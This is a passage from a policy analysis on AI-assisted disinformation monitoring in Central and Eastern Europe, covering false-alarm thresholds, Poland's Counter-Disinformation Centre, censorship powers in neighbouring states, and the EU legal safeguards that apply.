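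The right threshold depends on what happens after the alert. Let *p* be the probability that a post belongs to a campaign. Acting on it is worthwhile if:

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a campaign post is 20 times as bad as making an analyst read a genuine one, analysts should read every post whose probability of belonging to a campaign is above 1/21, or about 5%. If publicly accusing an innocent person is 20 times as bad as missing a campaign post, an accusation requires a probability above 20/21, or about 95%. The weights are a political judgement. A team can use a low threshold for reading and a much higher one for accusing, provided its probabilities are reliable.

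Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė and colleagues warn that attackers may concentrate on Russian because detectors are weaker in that language. If a team responds by lowering its detection threshold for Russian, the additional false alarms will all affect people who write in Russian.

### Does human review solve the problem?

Human review helps, but even careful reviewers will miss many false alerts when the detector produces so many. Suppose reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of the 19,980 false alerts and correctly confirm 90% of the 900 real ones. They would confirm alerts on 999 genuine posts and 810 campaign posts, so more than half of the confirmed alerts would be wrong.

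Reviewers may also defer to the model. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues described earlier, people believed true headlines less after ChatGPT wrongly called them false. The participants were ordinary readers, and trained analysts might be harder to mislead. The person who audited Schneider and colleagues' filter found its reasoning logical even for most of the labels they had disagreed with, so reviewers should decide before they see the model's explanation.

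An extra review does not always improve decisions. Agarwal and colleagues cite a natural experiment at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5 to 10% of draft opinions for a quality check. The check had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back. The Board was checking legal opinions rather than social media posts, but its reviewers probably had more time for each case than content moderators do.

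Agarwal and colleagues also point out that a platform's software, reviewers and auditors often follow the same rules. If those rules treat all opposition to NATO exercises as hostile, the software and reviewers could wrongly flag a worried villager's complaint, and the auditors could record the decision as correct.

Outside reviewers are less likely to share such a mistake. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 491 decisions from independent dispute bodies, and 295 went against it. These were contested cases, so they do not show how often Facebook's ordinary reviews are wrong. Facebook implemented the outcome in only 32% of the disputes. Language can be another obstacle. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, considers content in most languages spoken in the EU, but people can complete its forms in only seven, and Polish is the only one from Central and Eastern Europe (*Transparency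 Report May 2026*, 2026).

An agency can test its reviewers by secretly mixing posts it knows are genuine into the queue of alerts. If the reviewers confirm many of these false alerts, the agency should not rely on their approval as a safeguard.

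## Could the defenders gain the power to censor?

They could, but the power would come from law, not software. Authorities in Hungary, Slovakia, Moldova and Ukraine have investigated critics, blocked websites or closed television channels without any known help from a language model. A model would make such powers easier to use, because it reduces the work of finding speech to act against. Poland's new Counter-Disinformation Centre has no known power to remove anything, and there is no public evidence that it uses language models. But the centre brings security services and prosecutors together in closed meetings, and its head has already named an opposition politician as a threat.

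### Cheap reading, loose categories and the next government

Reading a million posts at ten seconds each would take one person about 2,800 hours, or 70 working weeks. Until recently, the time required protected obscure speakers even from governments that wanted to watch them. A cost of thousands of euros put the PROMPT team off commercial language models, but that would be a small sum for a ministry.

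A language model is also easy to redirect to a new target. An official could take the German filter built by Schneider and colleagues, replace the Russian storylines in its prompt with an opposition party's slogans, delete the instruction to ignore ordinary criticism of the government and run it again the same day. An older classifier would have needed a new set of labelled texts, and the people labelling them might have objected or talked to a journalist.

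"Hostile narrative" is a loose category because it covers both sincere posts and paid imitations of them. Officials can also add narratives to it, each time for a reason that seems good during a pandemic, a war or an energy crisis.

The next government inherits the software, the watch lists and the archive of saved posts. People cannot take back what they wrote freely under the previous government. The argument therefore holds even if the system's founders are honest.

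Defenders reply that reading public posts removes nothing. Platforms refused or ignored most of what Poland's NASK reported in the first half of 2026, which is good evidence that the agency lacks the power to censor. Exposing a campaign also adds speech and leaves the original posts up, so readers can judge the accusation for themselves. Inaction is not neutral when a foreign state poses as thousands of citizens, and a late defence can lead to harsher measures, as when Romania annulled an election.

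These replies answer the claim that monitoring is already censorship, but not the fear that it could become censorship. A state that keeps records can encourage self-censorship without deleting any posts. An accusation from a ministry also differs from one in a newspaper, because prosecutors and regulators may act on it. The danger of inaction is a reason to have some defence, but it doesn't show which kind to choose. For example, researchers could expose Doppelganger's fake accounts without keeping files on Poles who dislike the EU.

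### Poland's Counter-Disinformation Centre

Prime Minister Donald Tusk signed the order creating the Centre on 29 September 2026, and it took effect the next day. The digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said Poland would be the first country in Europe with a single common centre against disinformation, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Gawkowski* (2026). That depends on what counts as a common centre, because his ministry's impact assessment, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Ocena skutków regulacji* (2026), lists Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency and France's VIGINUM as earlier models.

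The Polish government's draft of 10 August, Prezes Rady Ministrów's *Zarządzenie Prezesa Rady Ministrów w sprawie Centrum Walki z Dezinformacją* (2026), describes an advisory body to the cabinet. It would coordinate the administration's work against disinformation, write opinions and recommendations, and pass information between offices. The digital minister or a representative would chair it. The other members would come from up to 22 offices, including the foreign, defence, interior and justice ministries, the police, the border guard, the National Prosecutor and the telecoms regulator. Poland's four main intelligence and counterintelligence services, civilian and military, would each have a seat.

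The final membership may be even wider. *Z dezinformacją jak z praworządnością. Zależy, kto ocenia* (Gwiazdowski, 2026), a column critical of the Centre, also lists representatives of the health, climate, culture and education ministers.

The draft does not let the Centre remove posts, block websites or fine anyone. But PCh24.pl's *Rząd Tuska* (2026), an article in a conservative Catholic outlet, calls the Centre's work censorship and claims that it has orders to fight Poles whose views differ from the government's. The article quotes the Centre's head, Paweł Olszewski, promising to act "offensively and proactively". He did not say that the targets would be critics of the government. In 24Kurier.pl's sponsored article, he described the work as exposing narratives aimed at Poland's security and getting ahead of campaigns.

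Critics have better arguments against the draft than that phrase. It does not define disinformation or limit the Centre to foreign campaigns. An order of April 2025, Prezes Rady Ministrów's *Zarządzenie nr 18 Prezesa Rady Ministrów* (2025), had created a team to counter *foreign* interference and manipulation. The digital ministry had also set up a Joint Operations Centre against disinformation, according to TVP Info's *Media publiczne łączą siły w walce z dezinformacją*. Yet the impact assessment claims that Poland lacked a body to give the cabinet coordinated support.

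The ministry's stated aims are broad too. They include "stability of public moods" and, eventually, eliminating disinformation, although Olszewski has said that the country will never be rid of it. The assessment adds that many Polish bills are the subject of disinformation, which also attacks institutions created to protect the state. The Centre is such an institution, so officials could come to treat criticism of it as disinformation.

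Outsiders will find the Centre hard to check. Its meetings are closed unless the chair decides otherwise, and everyone who attends must be eligible to see classified information. Its secretary can ask members for information and expect it within three days, or sooner in security matters. A resolution that the chair circulates in writing passes if nobody comments by the deadline. The annual report goes to the cabinet, and the draft does not require anyone to publish it.

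gov.pl's *Uzasadnienie*, the government's formal justification, says that open meetings would let the people behind disinformation adapt to the state's plans. It says the government skipped public consultation for security reasons and because the order binds only offices under the prime minister. Security justifies keeping a live investigation secret, but it hardly justifies withholding a definition of disinformation or a yearly count of mistakes. The order does bind only those offices, but an official warning can still harm a private person. The ministry plans to evaluate the Centre by counting its meetings and opinions, which would not reveal a false accusation.

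An advisory council to the foreign ministry has shown more concern about this. In its *Recommendations on countering disinformation in the information environment*, published on gov.pl, the council asks for an assessment of whether Poland needs stricter criminal law against those who spread disinformation. It insists that any change respect freedom of speech and not reinforce the narrative of alleged "censorship". Officials could meet the second condition, but not the first, with better publicity alone.

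### When the threat is a politician

Grzegorz Braun leads the Confederation of the Polish Crown, a far-right party, and won about 6% of the vote in the 2025 presidential election. EU DisinfoLab, summarising a Polskie Radio report, writes that Olszewski named Braun and the pro-Russian Kamraty movement as threats to state security.

Other members of the government have made accusations at least as strong. In Do Rzeczy's *Brauna należy traktować poważnie* (2026), government spokesman Adam Szłapka calls Braun a serious threat to Polish interests. Interior minister Marcin Kierwiński said that representatives of Braun's party were evidently agents of influence for "those from the East" and that the president should not invite them to the National Security Council. NCZAS.INFO, an outlet sympathetic to Braun, objects in *Kierwiński atakuje* (2026) that Kierwiński gave no evidence.

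In a democracy, ministers may call an opponent such as Braun dangerous. He can answer them, and voters can decide whom to believe. If the services had evidence that Russia directed a Polish party, keeping it secret until after an election could do more harm than publishing it. But calling someone an "agent of influence" alleges a link to a foreign state, so it needs the kind of evidence that the attribution framework from Riga and Helsinki requires.

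Olszewski's statement is the more troublesome one because of his job. According to Warsaw Business Journal, the Centre will coordinate the Secure Elections 2027 programme, which includes monitoring disinformation before the parliamentary vote. Braun's party will probably compete in that vote, so the person in charge of protecting the election has already taken a public position on a likely contestant.

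A language model could add to this problem without further instruction from Olszewski. If the analysts' list of hostile narratives included opposition to aid for Ukraine, a filter would flag many of Braun's sincere supporters. The head's opinion could then seem to have statistical support, even though the result came mainly from the choice of narratives. However, the original accusation came from a politician, and no software is known to have been behind it.

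### What else counts as hostile?

Polish officials distinguish criticism from hostile activity, but their examples show how hard it is to separate the two. In CEReport's *Poland intensifies counter-disinformation efforts over SAFE programme*, on an EU defence loan scheme, the defence minister calls criticism normal but says, "Trolling, disinformation, manipulation, and lies about Poland's security policy are hostile actions." The minister also counts activity aimed at destroying trust in the state or undermining European unity as hostile, which could include a Pole's honest campaign to leave the EU.

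According to Rzeczpospolita, a deputy climate minister told parliament that pro-Russian circles were spreading disinformation about Poland's deposit scheme for drinks containers. That may well be true, since campaigns often exploit real complaints. But people can also resent having to return bottles to a shop without being influenced by Russian propaganda.

Gwiazdowski adds that the same deputy minister's department boasts that it has given up water in plastic bottles, while an official safety guide advises a family of four to store 36 litres of water, preferably in plastic bottles. He asks which of these is the disinformation. Neither is, because ministry staff can drink tap water while households prepare for emergencies. His broader question of who decides what counts as disinformation is harder to dismiss when the body that decides has not published a definition.

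NASK has begun to look at culture as well as politics. In November 2026, its *Disinformation Analysis Center* published an item describing pan-Slavic narratives as a tool of Russia's "cognitive warfare". The hashtag #Slavic had reached an estimated 120 million users with content about Slavic culture, humour, fashion and stereotypes. Russia may well exploit a common Slavic identity, but the figure includes people who only wanted to see jokes or fashion. A few days earlier, NASK had warned about influence operations in video games, which 15.9 million Poles play, and mentioned players' communities on Discord and Reddit. If monitoring followed each of these warnings, it would soon cover much of ordinary life.

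The most careful Polish critic, Rowiński (2026), accepts in *Walka rządu z dezinformacją wygląda jak krok do rozprawy z demokracją* that disinformation from hostile states is a real danger and that a defence is needed. He praises NASK's lessons on checking sources and approves of pointing out a false number, a manipulated chart or an invented quotation. But he objects to a state institute labelling whole political or moral narratives as disinformation, because it then settles disputes that belong to public debate. He worries especially about schools, where pupils could receive a ready-made verdict along with the tools for reaching their own.

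This distinction also applies to the software, since claim matching deals with particular statements, while clustering and stance detection sort people's opinions. To meet Rowiński's objection, a state could let its analysts use clustering to find coordinated accounts but forbid them to publish narrative labels as findings of falsehood. This would not satisfy everyone, because people also disagree about facts, but it would keep the state out of many arguments about values.

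### Does the Centre use language models?

There is no public evidence that the Centre uses language models. The draft order, its justification and the impact assessment don't mention AI, and the October announcement describes no language models. Olszewski said that the Centre's members would be experts "thinking operationally, not data analysts". The ministry also expects the Centre to work within existing budgets and staffing, so it is unlikely to set up a large new monitoring system of its own.

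The Centre could still receive a language model's output from someone else. The draft gives a seat to a research institute that works on disinformation under the digital minister. This description fits NASK, which monitors social media using methods it has not fully described. The chair can also commission analysis from outside organisations at the ministry's expense, and a member or contractor could use a model to find or draft alerts for StopDezinfo, the Centre's planned website. A rule that covered only the Centre's own software would therefore miss the most likely way for a model's output to reach the Centre.

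### Four countries, four kinds of power

| Country | Legal power | Used against | Known role of language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Investigations and public reports | An anti-corruption group and a newsroom | None |
| Slovakia | Temporary power to block websites | Four websites | None |
| Moldova | Emergency suspension of licences | Twelve television channels | None |
| Ukraine | Sanctions and martial law | Television channels and websites | None in the closures, though state bodies use AI for monitoring |

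Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office is the clearest case of a government stretching the meaning of "foreign interference". The office opened in February 2024 under Viktor Orbán's government, with the declared purpose of protecting the country from such interference. It could demand information and publish reports but could not impose fines, and the law offered no appeal against its findings. In June 2024 it opened investigations into Transparency International Hungary, an anti-corruption group, and Átlátszó, an investigative newsroom. Both had received grants from Western rather than Russian sources.

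In May 2025 the governing party introduced a bill that would have let the government list organisations on the Office's recommendation and restrict their funding, but it postponed the vote the following month. The Office could do harm without removing any articles, because an official accusation can frighten donors and sources. This is the best counterexample to the claim that exposure only adds speech. The Office needed little technology, since grants to well-known organisations are easy to find.

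Slovakia had a stronger power but kept it for a shorter time. Days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, parliament allowed the National Security Authority to block websites for harmful activity, including serious disinformation. The authority blocked Hlavné správy and three other sites. There were grounds to suspect Hlavné správy, since police charged one of its contributors with spying for Russia in the same month as the block. But the authority did not publish detailed reasons, so readers could not judge whether the evidence justified blocking a whole site.

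Slovakia's power to block websites lapsed at the end of September 2022. A year later Robert Fico returned as prime minister, and in November 2023 he called four major Slovak news outlets hostile. No one can know whether his government would have blocked them. But without the expiry date, a law written to stop pro-Russian sites would have passed to a prime minister with very different ideas about which media were dangerous. The expiry date would have given the same protection whether officials had found the sites by hand or with a language model.

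A Moldovan commission with emergency powers suspended the licences of six television channels in December 2022 and of six more in October 2023, shortly before local elections. It based the first suspensions on the broadcasting regulator's findings about how the channels had covered the war and national events, and the second on the channels' ownership and suspected links to fugitive oligarchs. Ownership is a better basis than opinion because a court can check who owns a channel. When the emergency ended in December 2023, a council that screens investments kept the suspensions in force.

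Moldova had good reason to fear Russian money in its media, so the closures may have been necessary. They may also have had limited effect, since viewers could still find many of the same presenters online. Either way, the closures stopped channels from broadcasting, which a dashboard cannot do.

Ukraine comes closest to the combination that critics fear. In February 2021, before the full-scale invasion, the president enacted National Security and Defence Council sanctions that took three pro-Russian television channels off the air. The Center for Countering Disinformation, which now uses AI every day, is part of the same council. After the invasion, the state merged the main channels' news into a single broadcast. In April 2022, three channels critical of the government, two of them linked to former president Petro Poroshenko, lost their places on the digital network without a clear public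 explanation. Officials can also order internet providers to block websites.

A country under invasion may restrict speech in ways that would be unacceptable in peacetime, for example to conceal troop movements. The loss of the three opposition channels is harder to explain as a wartime need. Nothing public suggests that a language model chose any of these targets. But Ukraine's existing institutions could connect a monitoring system to a blocking order, so ending the emergency powers when the war ends matters more there than in Poland.

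### The American accusation

The US government argues more broadly that European rules and the groups that study disinformation censor Americans. Vice President JD Vance told the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that Europe's retreat from free speech worried him more than Russia or China did, and cited Romania's annulled election. In May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions for foreigners involved in censoring Americans. In early December, the State Department told consulates to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in fact-checking or content moderation.

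On 23 December 2025, the United States barred five Europeans from entering the country. One was Thierry Breton, who helped create the DSA as an EU commissioner. The others were Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse. Ahmed already lived in the United States, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the authorities from detaining him.

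The American complaint is partly reasonable, because platforms often apply one set of rules worldwide, so European pressure on a company could lead it to remove a post that an American wrote for other Americans. The complaint is much weaker against researchers and fact-checkers, who can publish a report or ask for a removal but cannot order one. With the visa bans, the American government is also punishing people for what they have said and advocated, which is close to what it accuses Europe of doing.

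The European Commission condemned the bans and replied that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate its own market, under rules that elected representatives adopted. President Emmanuel Macron of France called the bans intimidation. Europeans can also answer the complaint about Americans' posts by limiting orders to their own territory. According to EU DisinfoLab, the French media regulator did this in late 2026, when it told Meta, Telegram and X to block access in France to the accounts of sanctioned Russian media.

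In October 2026 the dispute reached an annual conference of disinformation researchers, held in Vilnius. EU DisinfoLab, the organiser, thanked those ensuring that European civil society "cannot be silenced, threatened, or undermined". Its letter to readers did not describe the pressure, which civil society groups asked the European Parliament to condemn. The conference went ahead, but the prospect of losing a visa or an American donor could still lead smaller groups in the region to avoid the subject.

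Accusations of censorship can themselves be part of a campaign. EU DisinfoLab reports that Britain's new National Centre for Information Defence already faces coordinated attacks of this kind. It also reports calls for the government to say what the centre will and won't do, which is a fair request whoever makes it. The Polish government could do this by publishing its definition of disinformation and a list of measures its own Centre may never take.

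## Which rules limit that power, and are they enough?

The rules protect people fairly well when a state removes their speech, but much less when it only watches them, labels them or complains to a platform. Someone whose post is removed can usually demand reasons and appeal, but people may never find out that an intelligence file lists their post as "hostile", and if they do, they may need years in court to have the file corrected.

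An earlier section included an invented post by a Pole who would not let NATO take their son to war. If a detector wrongly attributed that post to a hostile campaign, the writer's protection would depend on who acted on the alert, and how.

### When may a state restrict speech?

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression. It binds Ukraine and Moldova as well as the EU's members, although a state can suspend some of its duties in wartime, as Ukraine did after the 2022 invasion. A restriction has to pass three tests:

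1. It must have a basis in law that is clear enough for people to foresee its effects.
2. It must serve an aim listed in the article, such as national security, public safety or protecting others' reputation.
3. It must be "necessary in a democratic society", meaning that it meets a pressing social need and goes no further than that need requires.

The European Court of Human Rights has held since *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976) that Article 10 also protects ideas that offend, shock or disturb. It therefore protects a Pole's opinion even if the Kremlin shares it.

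Two judgments show how the Court applies the tests. In *OOO Flavus v. Russia* (2020), Russian prosecutors had ordered opposition websites blocked without going to court. The Court found a violation and treated blocking a whole site as an extreme measure that needs its own justification, beyond the reasons for blocking a particular page. In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), Moldova's regulator had revoked the licence of a television channel whose news repeatedly favoured one party. The Court accepted this because the law required balanced news, the regulator had tried milder penalties first, and the channel could challenge the decision in court. Broadcasters accept the duty of balance with their licences, so the judgment is weak support for removing an individual's posts.

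NIT lost its licence ten years before the final judgment, so the Strasbourg court is of little use to someone who wants a post restored before an election. Article 10 also mainly restricts states. If a platform removes the Pole's post under its own rules after a tip from an agency, the author would first have to show that the state was responsible for the removal.

### What the Digital Services Act gives the user

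The DSA applies directly in every EU country, but not in Ukraine or Moldova. Authorities get the power to order removals from national law, but the DSA regulates the form of those orders. An order must give its legal basis and reasons, identify the exact content and explain how to appeal. The platform then has to tell the content's author about the order.

Most removals begin with a report or with the platform's own software. Platforms must handle reports from trusted flaggers first, but they still decide themselves whether to remove the content. A national coordinator certifies the flaggers and can suspend one that sends too many inaccurate reports. Public bodies can become trusted flaggers, so a state agency could get its reports handled first.

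If the platform removes the Pole's post, shows it to fewer people or suspends the account, it must explain why and say whether it used automated tools. It must also disclose whether it acted on a formal notice of illegal content. It has to name the sender only where "strictly necessary", so the Pole might never learn that a state agency was involved.

The author then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not leave the decision to software alone. The next step is to take the dispute to a certified body, which normally has 90 days to decide. Its decisions do not bind the platform, which helps explain why Facebook implemented so few of them. The author can also go to court at any stage.

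These rules on removal orders and trusted flaggers concern illegal content, but most disinformation is legal. The DSA deals with legal disinformation mainly by requiring services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public debate. These services now include ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated as a very large search engine, according to EU DisinfoLab. A company can reduce such risks by changing its recommendations or removing fake accounts. It can also be overcautious and show all posts on a sensitive subject to fewer people, and a court would then have no official order to review.

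Enforcement can also be too weak. EU DisinfoLab reports that fraud claims made up a quarter of the disinformation that fact-checkers refuted around Spain's election of 29 November 2026. Spain's coordinator lacked the power to press platforms to act.

### Where the AI Act stops

The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI, but Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company operates them. The Act therefore does not cover a monitoring tool that a defence ministry uses only for defence, though it would apply if a civilian ministry bought the same tool for its own work.

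Even where the EU's AI Act applies, its strictest duties might not cover tools for monitoring information operations. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes some police profiling and systems intended to influence how people vote. A dashboard that groups public posts by narrative is not clearly on that list, so a civilian agency using one could probably avoid the testing, record-keeping and human oversight that the Act requires for high-risk uses.

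The Act's first bans took effect in February 2025, and its transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules were originally due the same day, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the ones covering uses such as policing until December 2027 at the latest. The transparency duties add little protection here. An agency must label AI-written text that it publishes to inform the public, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, so a warning that a model drafted and an official edited would not need a label.

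### May an agency collect everyone's public posts?

A public post is still personal data if it can be linked to a person. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a civilian agency needs a task defined in law before it collects such posts. It may collect only the data the task requires, and it must correct errors and delete the data when no longer needed.

The GDPR gives political opinions extra protection, but makes an exception for information that people have "manifestly made public". This exception will often cover a post itself, but is less likely to cover what a model infers from many posts. In a 2022 Lithuanian case about declarations of private interests, the EU's Court of Justice decided that data from which someone can deduce sensitive facts needs the same protection as the facts themselves. A label such as "opposes NATO", attached to a named account, seems to be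 such a deduction.

An agency could reduce this problem by grouping posts without keeping the authors' names. But it needs data about accounts to recognise coordination, so the most reliable way to find fake accounts is also more intrusive.

The police have their own EU data protection rules. Intelligence services' national security work falls outside EU data protection law, but the European Convention on Human Rights still applies to them. In *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000), the Romanian intelligence service had wrongly recorded that a man once belonged to a far-right movement, apparently confusing him with someone of the same name. The Strasbourg court found a violation of his right to private life. It held that even public information can fall under this right when authorities systematically collect and store it. Unlike Rotaru, most people in such files do not know about them.

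The table summarises the gaps for an EU country. In Ukraine and Moldova, the Convention and national law have to do all the work.

| What the state does | Main limits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a platform to remove an illegal post | Article 10, the DSA, national law | In Poland, a general procedure for such orders |
| Reports a lawful post under a platform's own rules | The user's DSA rights against the platform | A duty to tell the user that the state was involved |
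| Publicly calls a person's posts hostile | Laws on reputation and accurate data | A quick way to obtain a correction |
| Has a civilian agency infer opinions from posts | Data protection law | Probably the AI Act's high-risk duties |
| Has an intelligence service do the same | The Convention, national law | The AI Act and EU data protection law |

The last row may become more important. EU DisinfoLab, citing Politico, reports that Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and Austria are expanding their intelligence services' powers in response to Russian and Chinese threats. When civilian offices and intelligence services work together, as in Poland's Counter-Disinformation Centre, it can also be hard to tell which rules apply to a shared alert.

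### Poland's two vetoes

Poland has twice failed to create a procedure for ordering platforms to block illegal content. President Karol Nawrocki vetoed the first bill on 9 January 2026, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish president vetoes bill on blocking illegal online content* (2026). He agreed with the aim of protecting children but called the method administrative censorship. Rzeczpospolita's *Nawrocki zawetował ustawę, ale rząd znalazł nietypowy sposób* (2026) reports that he objected because the bill would have given citizens 14 days to challenge an official's decision instead of what he considered real court oversight.

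The digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, called the veto "a safety clause for paedophiles and fraudsters", according to Brussels Signal's *Polish president vetoes government's attempt to implement EU's digital regime* (2026). The Panoptykon Foundation, which campaigns against surveillance, had published an appeal by 132 experts in favour of the bill, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish president vetoes Orwellian law allowing blocking of online content* (2026). Verfassungsblog's *Lost in Translation* (2026) argues that Nawrocki had adopted an American idea of free speech that does not suit European law.

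The government then split the bill in two. Nawrocki signed the part that appoints the head of UKE, the telecoms regulator, as Poland's digital services coordinator, and it took effect on 6 November. He vetoed the other part, which contained the blocking powers, on 13 November. Both dates come from wPolityce.pl's *Kluczowa decyzja prezydenta! Zawetował tę ustawę* (2026).

The second bill was narrower than the word "censorship" suggests. The committee version of 29 July, in the Sejm's *Sprawozdanie Komisji Cyfryzacji, Innowacyjności i Nowoczesnych Technologii* (2026), allowed blocking only for listed offences, which included fraud, identity theft, threats and child sexual abuse but not disinformation. The evidence of illegality had to leave no doubt, and the regulators had to publish their decisions. The officials handling cases could not belong to a political party, though the only check was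 their own declaration. Users could also ask for an order to restore a lawful post that a platform had wrongly removed, so with the veto they lost a remedy against censorship by platforms.

The bill also had weaknesses. The author of a post would have had only two days to respond and would have needed to give a name and address to become a party to the case. In *Formularz zgłaszania uwag*, the Polish Information Processing Society's comments on an earlier draft, Ostrowska, Wojsyk and colleagues (2026) considered the list of offences too broad and imprecise.

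Nawrocki's most serious objection was to blocking whole domains. According to Petryszyn (2026), in *Prezydenckie weto i obawy o cenzurę*, he argued that a single illegal comment could take down an entire news site and that officials could use this threat to influence how platforms moderate. The July text would have let officials block a domain only if they had no other effective way to enforce an order and one of three further conditions applied: the site mainly spread illegal content, blocking only that content would not work, or the provider had ignored a second demand. The third condition set no minimum amount of illegal content, so one comment could in principle have been enough, but only after the provider had ignored the second demand. The register of blocked domains would have been exempt from Poland's freedom of information law. The domain-blocking provisions deserved to be rewritten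 because *Flavus* requires a separate justification for blocking a whole site.

*Ekspertki o decyzji prezydenta* (Kozak and Giza, 2026) reports that Nawrocki also complained that the Senate had widened officials' powers late in the process. The July text gave officials no power over three offences, including threats based on race or political affiliation. But *Polish president vetoes law on removing harmful online content, warning of "censorship"* (Tilles, 2026) lists such threats among the content that regulators could have ordered blocked under the final bill. This may be the change he meant. He insisted that only judges should decide whether something is a crime. Strasbourg case law is less strict and can accept another independent body if it hears the people affected and a court can review its decisions.

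Gawkowski replied that the veto would hurt citizens and benefit large platforms. The lawyers Kozak and Giza call the rules an imperfect but useful start. According to Petryszyn, Nawrocki also argued that national and EU law already give the state the tools to fight such crimes. The government's explanation of the bill to the Sejm does list several existing ways to block content, including one used by the Internal Security Agency. The bill would have left the agency's procedure for terrorism and espionage cases unchanged. Since 2023, Polish criminal law has also punished disinformation spread on behalf of a foreign intelligence service. The dispute therefore mattered more for victims of fraud and abuse than for the defence against Russian campaigns.

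As of December 2026, Poles have a coordinator and the same DSA rights against platforms as other EU citizens, but the state has no general procedure for blocking or restoring posts. In May 2025, the Commission took Poland to the EU's Court of Justice over its delay in implementing the DSA. The second veto could add to the legal and financial consequences, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *President vetoes law blocking illegal content on the internet* (2026).

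### What could agencies do beyond the law?

Agencies can reduce the remaining risks by limiting themselves. The Swedish and French agencies, which served as models for Poland's new centre, already limit themselves in some ways. According to EU DisinfoLab, a recent OECD report drew on both, and on Lithuania, to advise the Netherlands on setting up its own unit.

The first safeguard is to flag behaviour instead of opinion. France's VIGINUM looks for foreign involvement and artificial or automated distribution as well as misleading content. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency deals with foreign influence aimed at Sweden, not with what Swedes say to one another. Poland's NASK has been less careful. *Cenzorskie przepisy* (Warzecha, 2026), a hostile opinion column, quotes a NASK bulletin from April 2025 headed "Disinformation: there are only two genders". Some campaigns exploit that subject,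 but many Poles sincerely hold the view, and a focus on behaviour would have kept NASK out of the argument. This safeguard would not protect activists whose open coordination resembles a bot network. It also would not stop a government from inventing a foreign link, as Hungary's treatment of Western grants shows.

Agencies can also separate detection from removal. VIGINUM investigates and publishes, while a separate regulator, Arcom, sends formal notices to platforms. When Arcom told Meta, Telegram and X to block sanctioned Russian media, it relied on EU sanctions, not on an analyst's view of a narrative. This separation requires a second institution to find a legal basis for removal. It is less useful if both institutions trust the same faulty alert, or if a minister calls the platform directly.

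A log of every request to a platform would help with such informal pressure. Platforms already have to publish how many orders they receive from each EU country, trusted flaggers report yearly, and NASK publishes detailed totals. But totals do not show whether an agency reported a Russian bot or an angry voter. An agency could publish each request after a delay, with personal data removed, and tell the post's author unless this would damage an investigation. A log would still miss unrecorded conversations, and it would reveal abuse only after it happened.

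Publishing error rates by language would show whether Russian speakers face more false accusations than others. The DSA requires this of the largest platforms, although half of those in the study described earlier did not comply. No state agency in the region is known to publish such figures for its own detector. A detector with good figures could still be biased against one party's supporters or use too broad a definition of "hostile".

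Outside auditors could examine the definition as well as the errors. VIGINUM already has outside overseers, and Sweden's parliamentary ombudsmen can investigate its agency as they can any other public body. For secret work, auditors would need security clearance and the right to choose which alerts they check, including discarded ones. Otherwise the agency could show them only its successes. Auditors usually cannot overrule a government that ignores their findings, so they depend on a parliament or court to act.

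The last safeguard is an end date, which forces a parliament to decide whether to keep a power. EU sanctions expire unless the member states renew them, and Slovakia's power to block websites lapsed after seven months. But renewal can become routine, and another institution can prolong a measure, as happened with Moldova's television licences. Records collected under a power also remain after it expires, so the law would need to set a separate date for deleting them.
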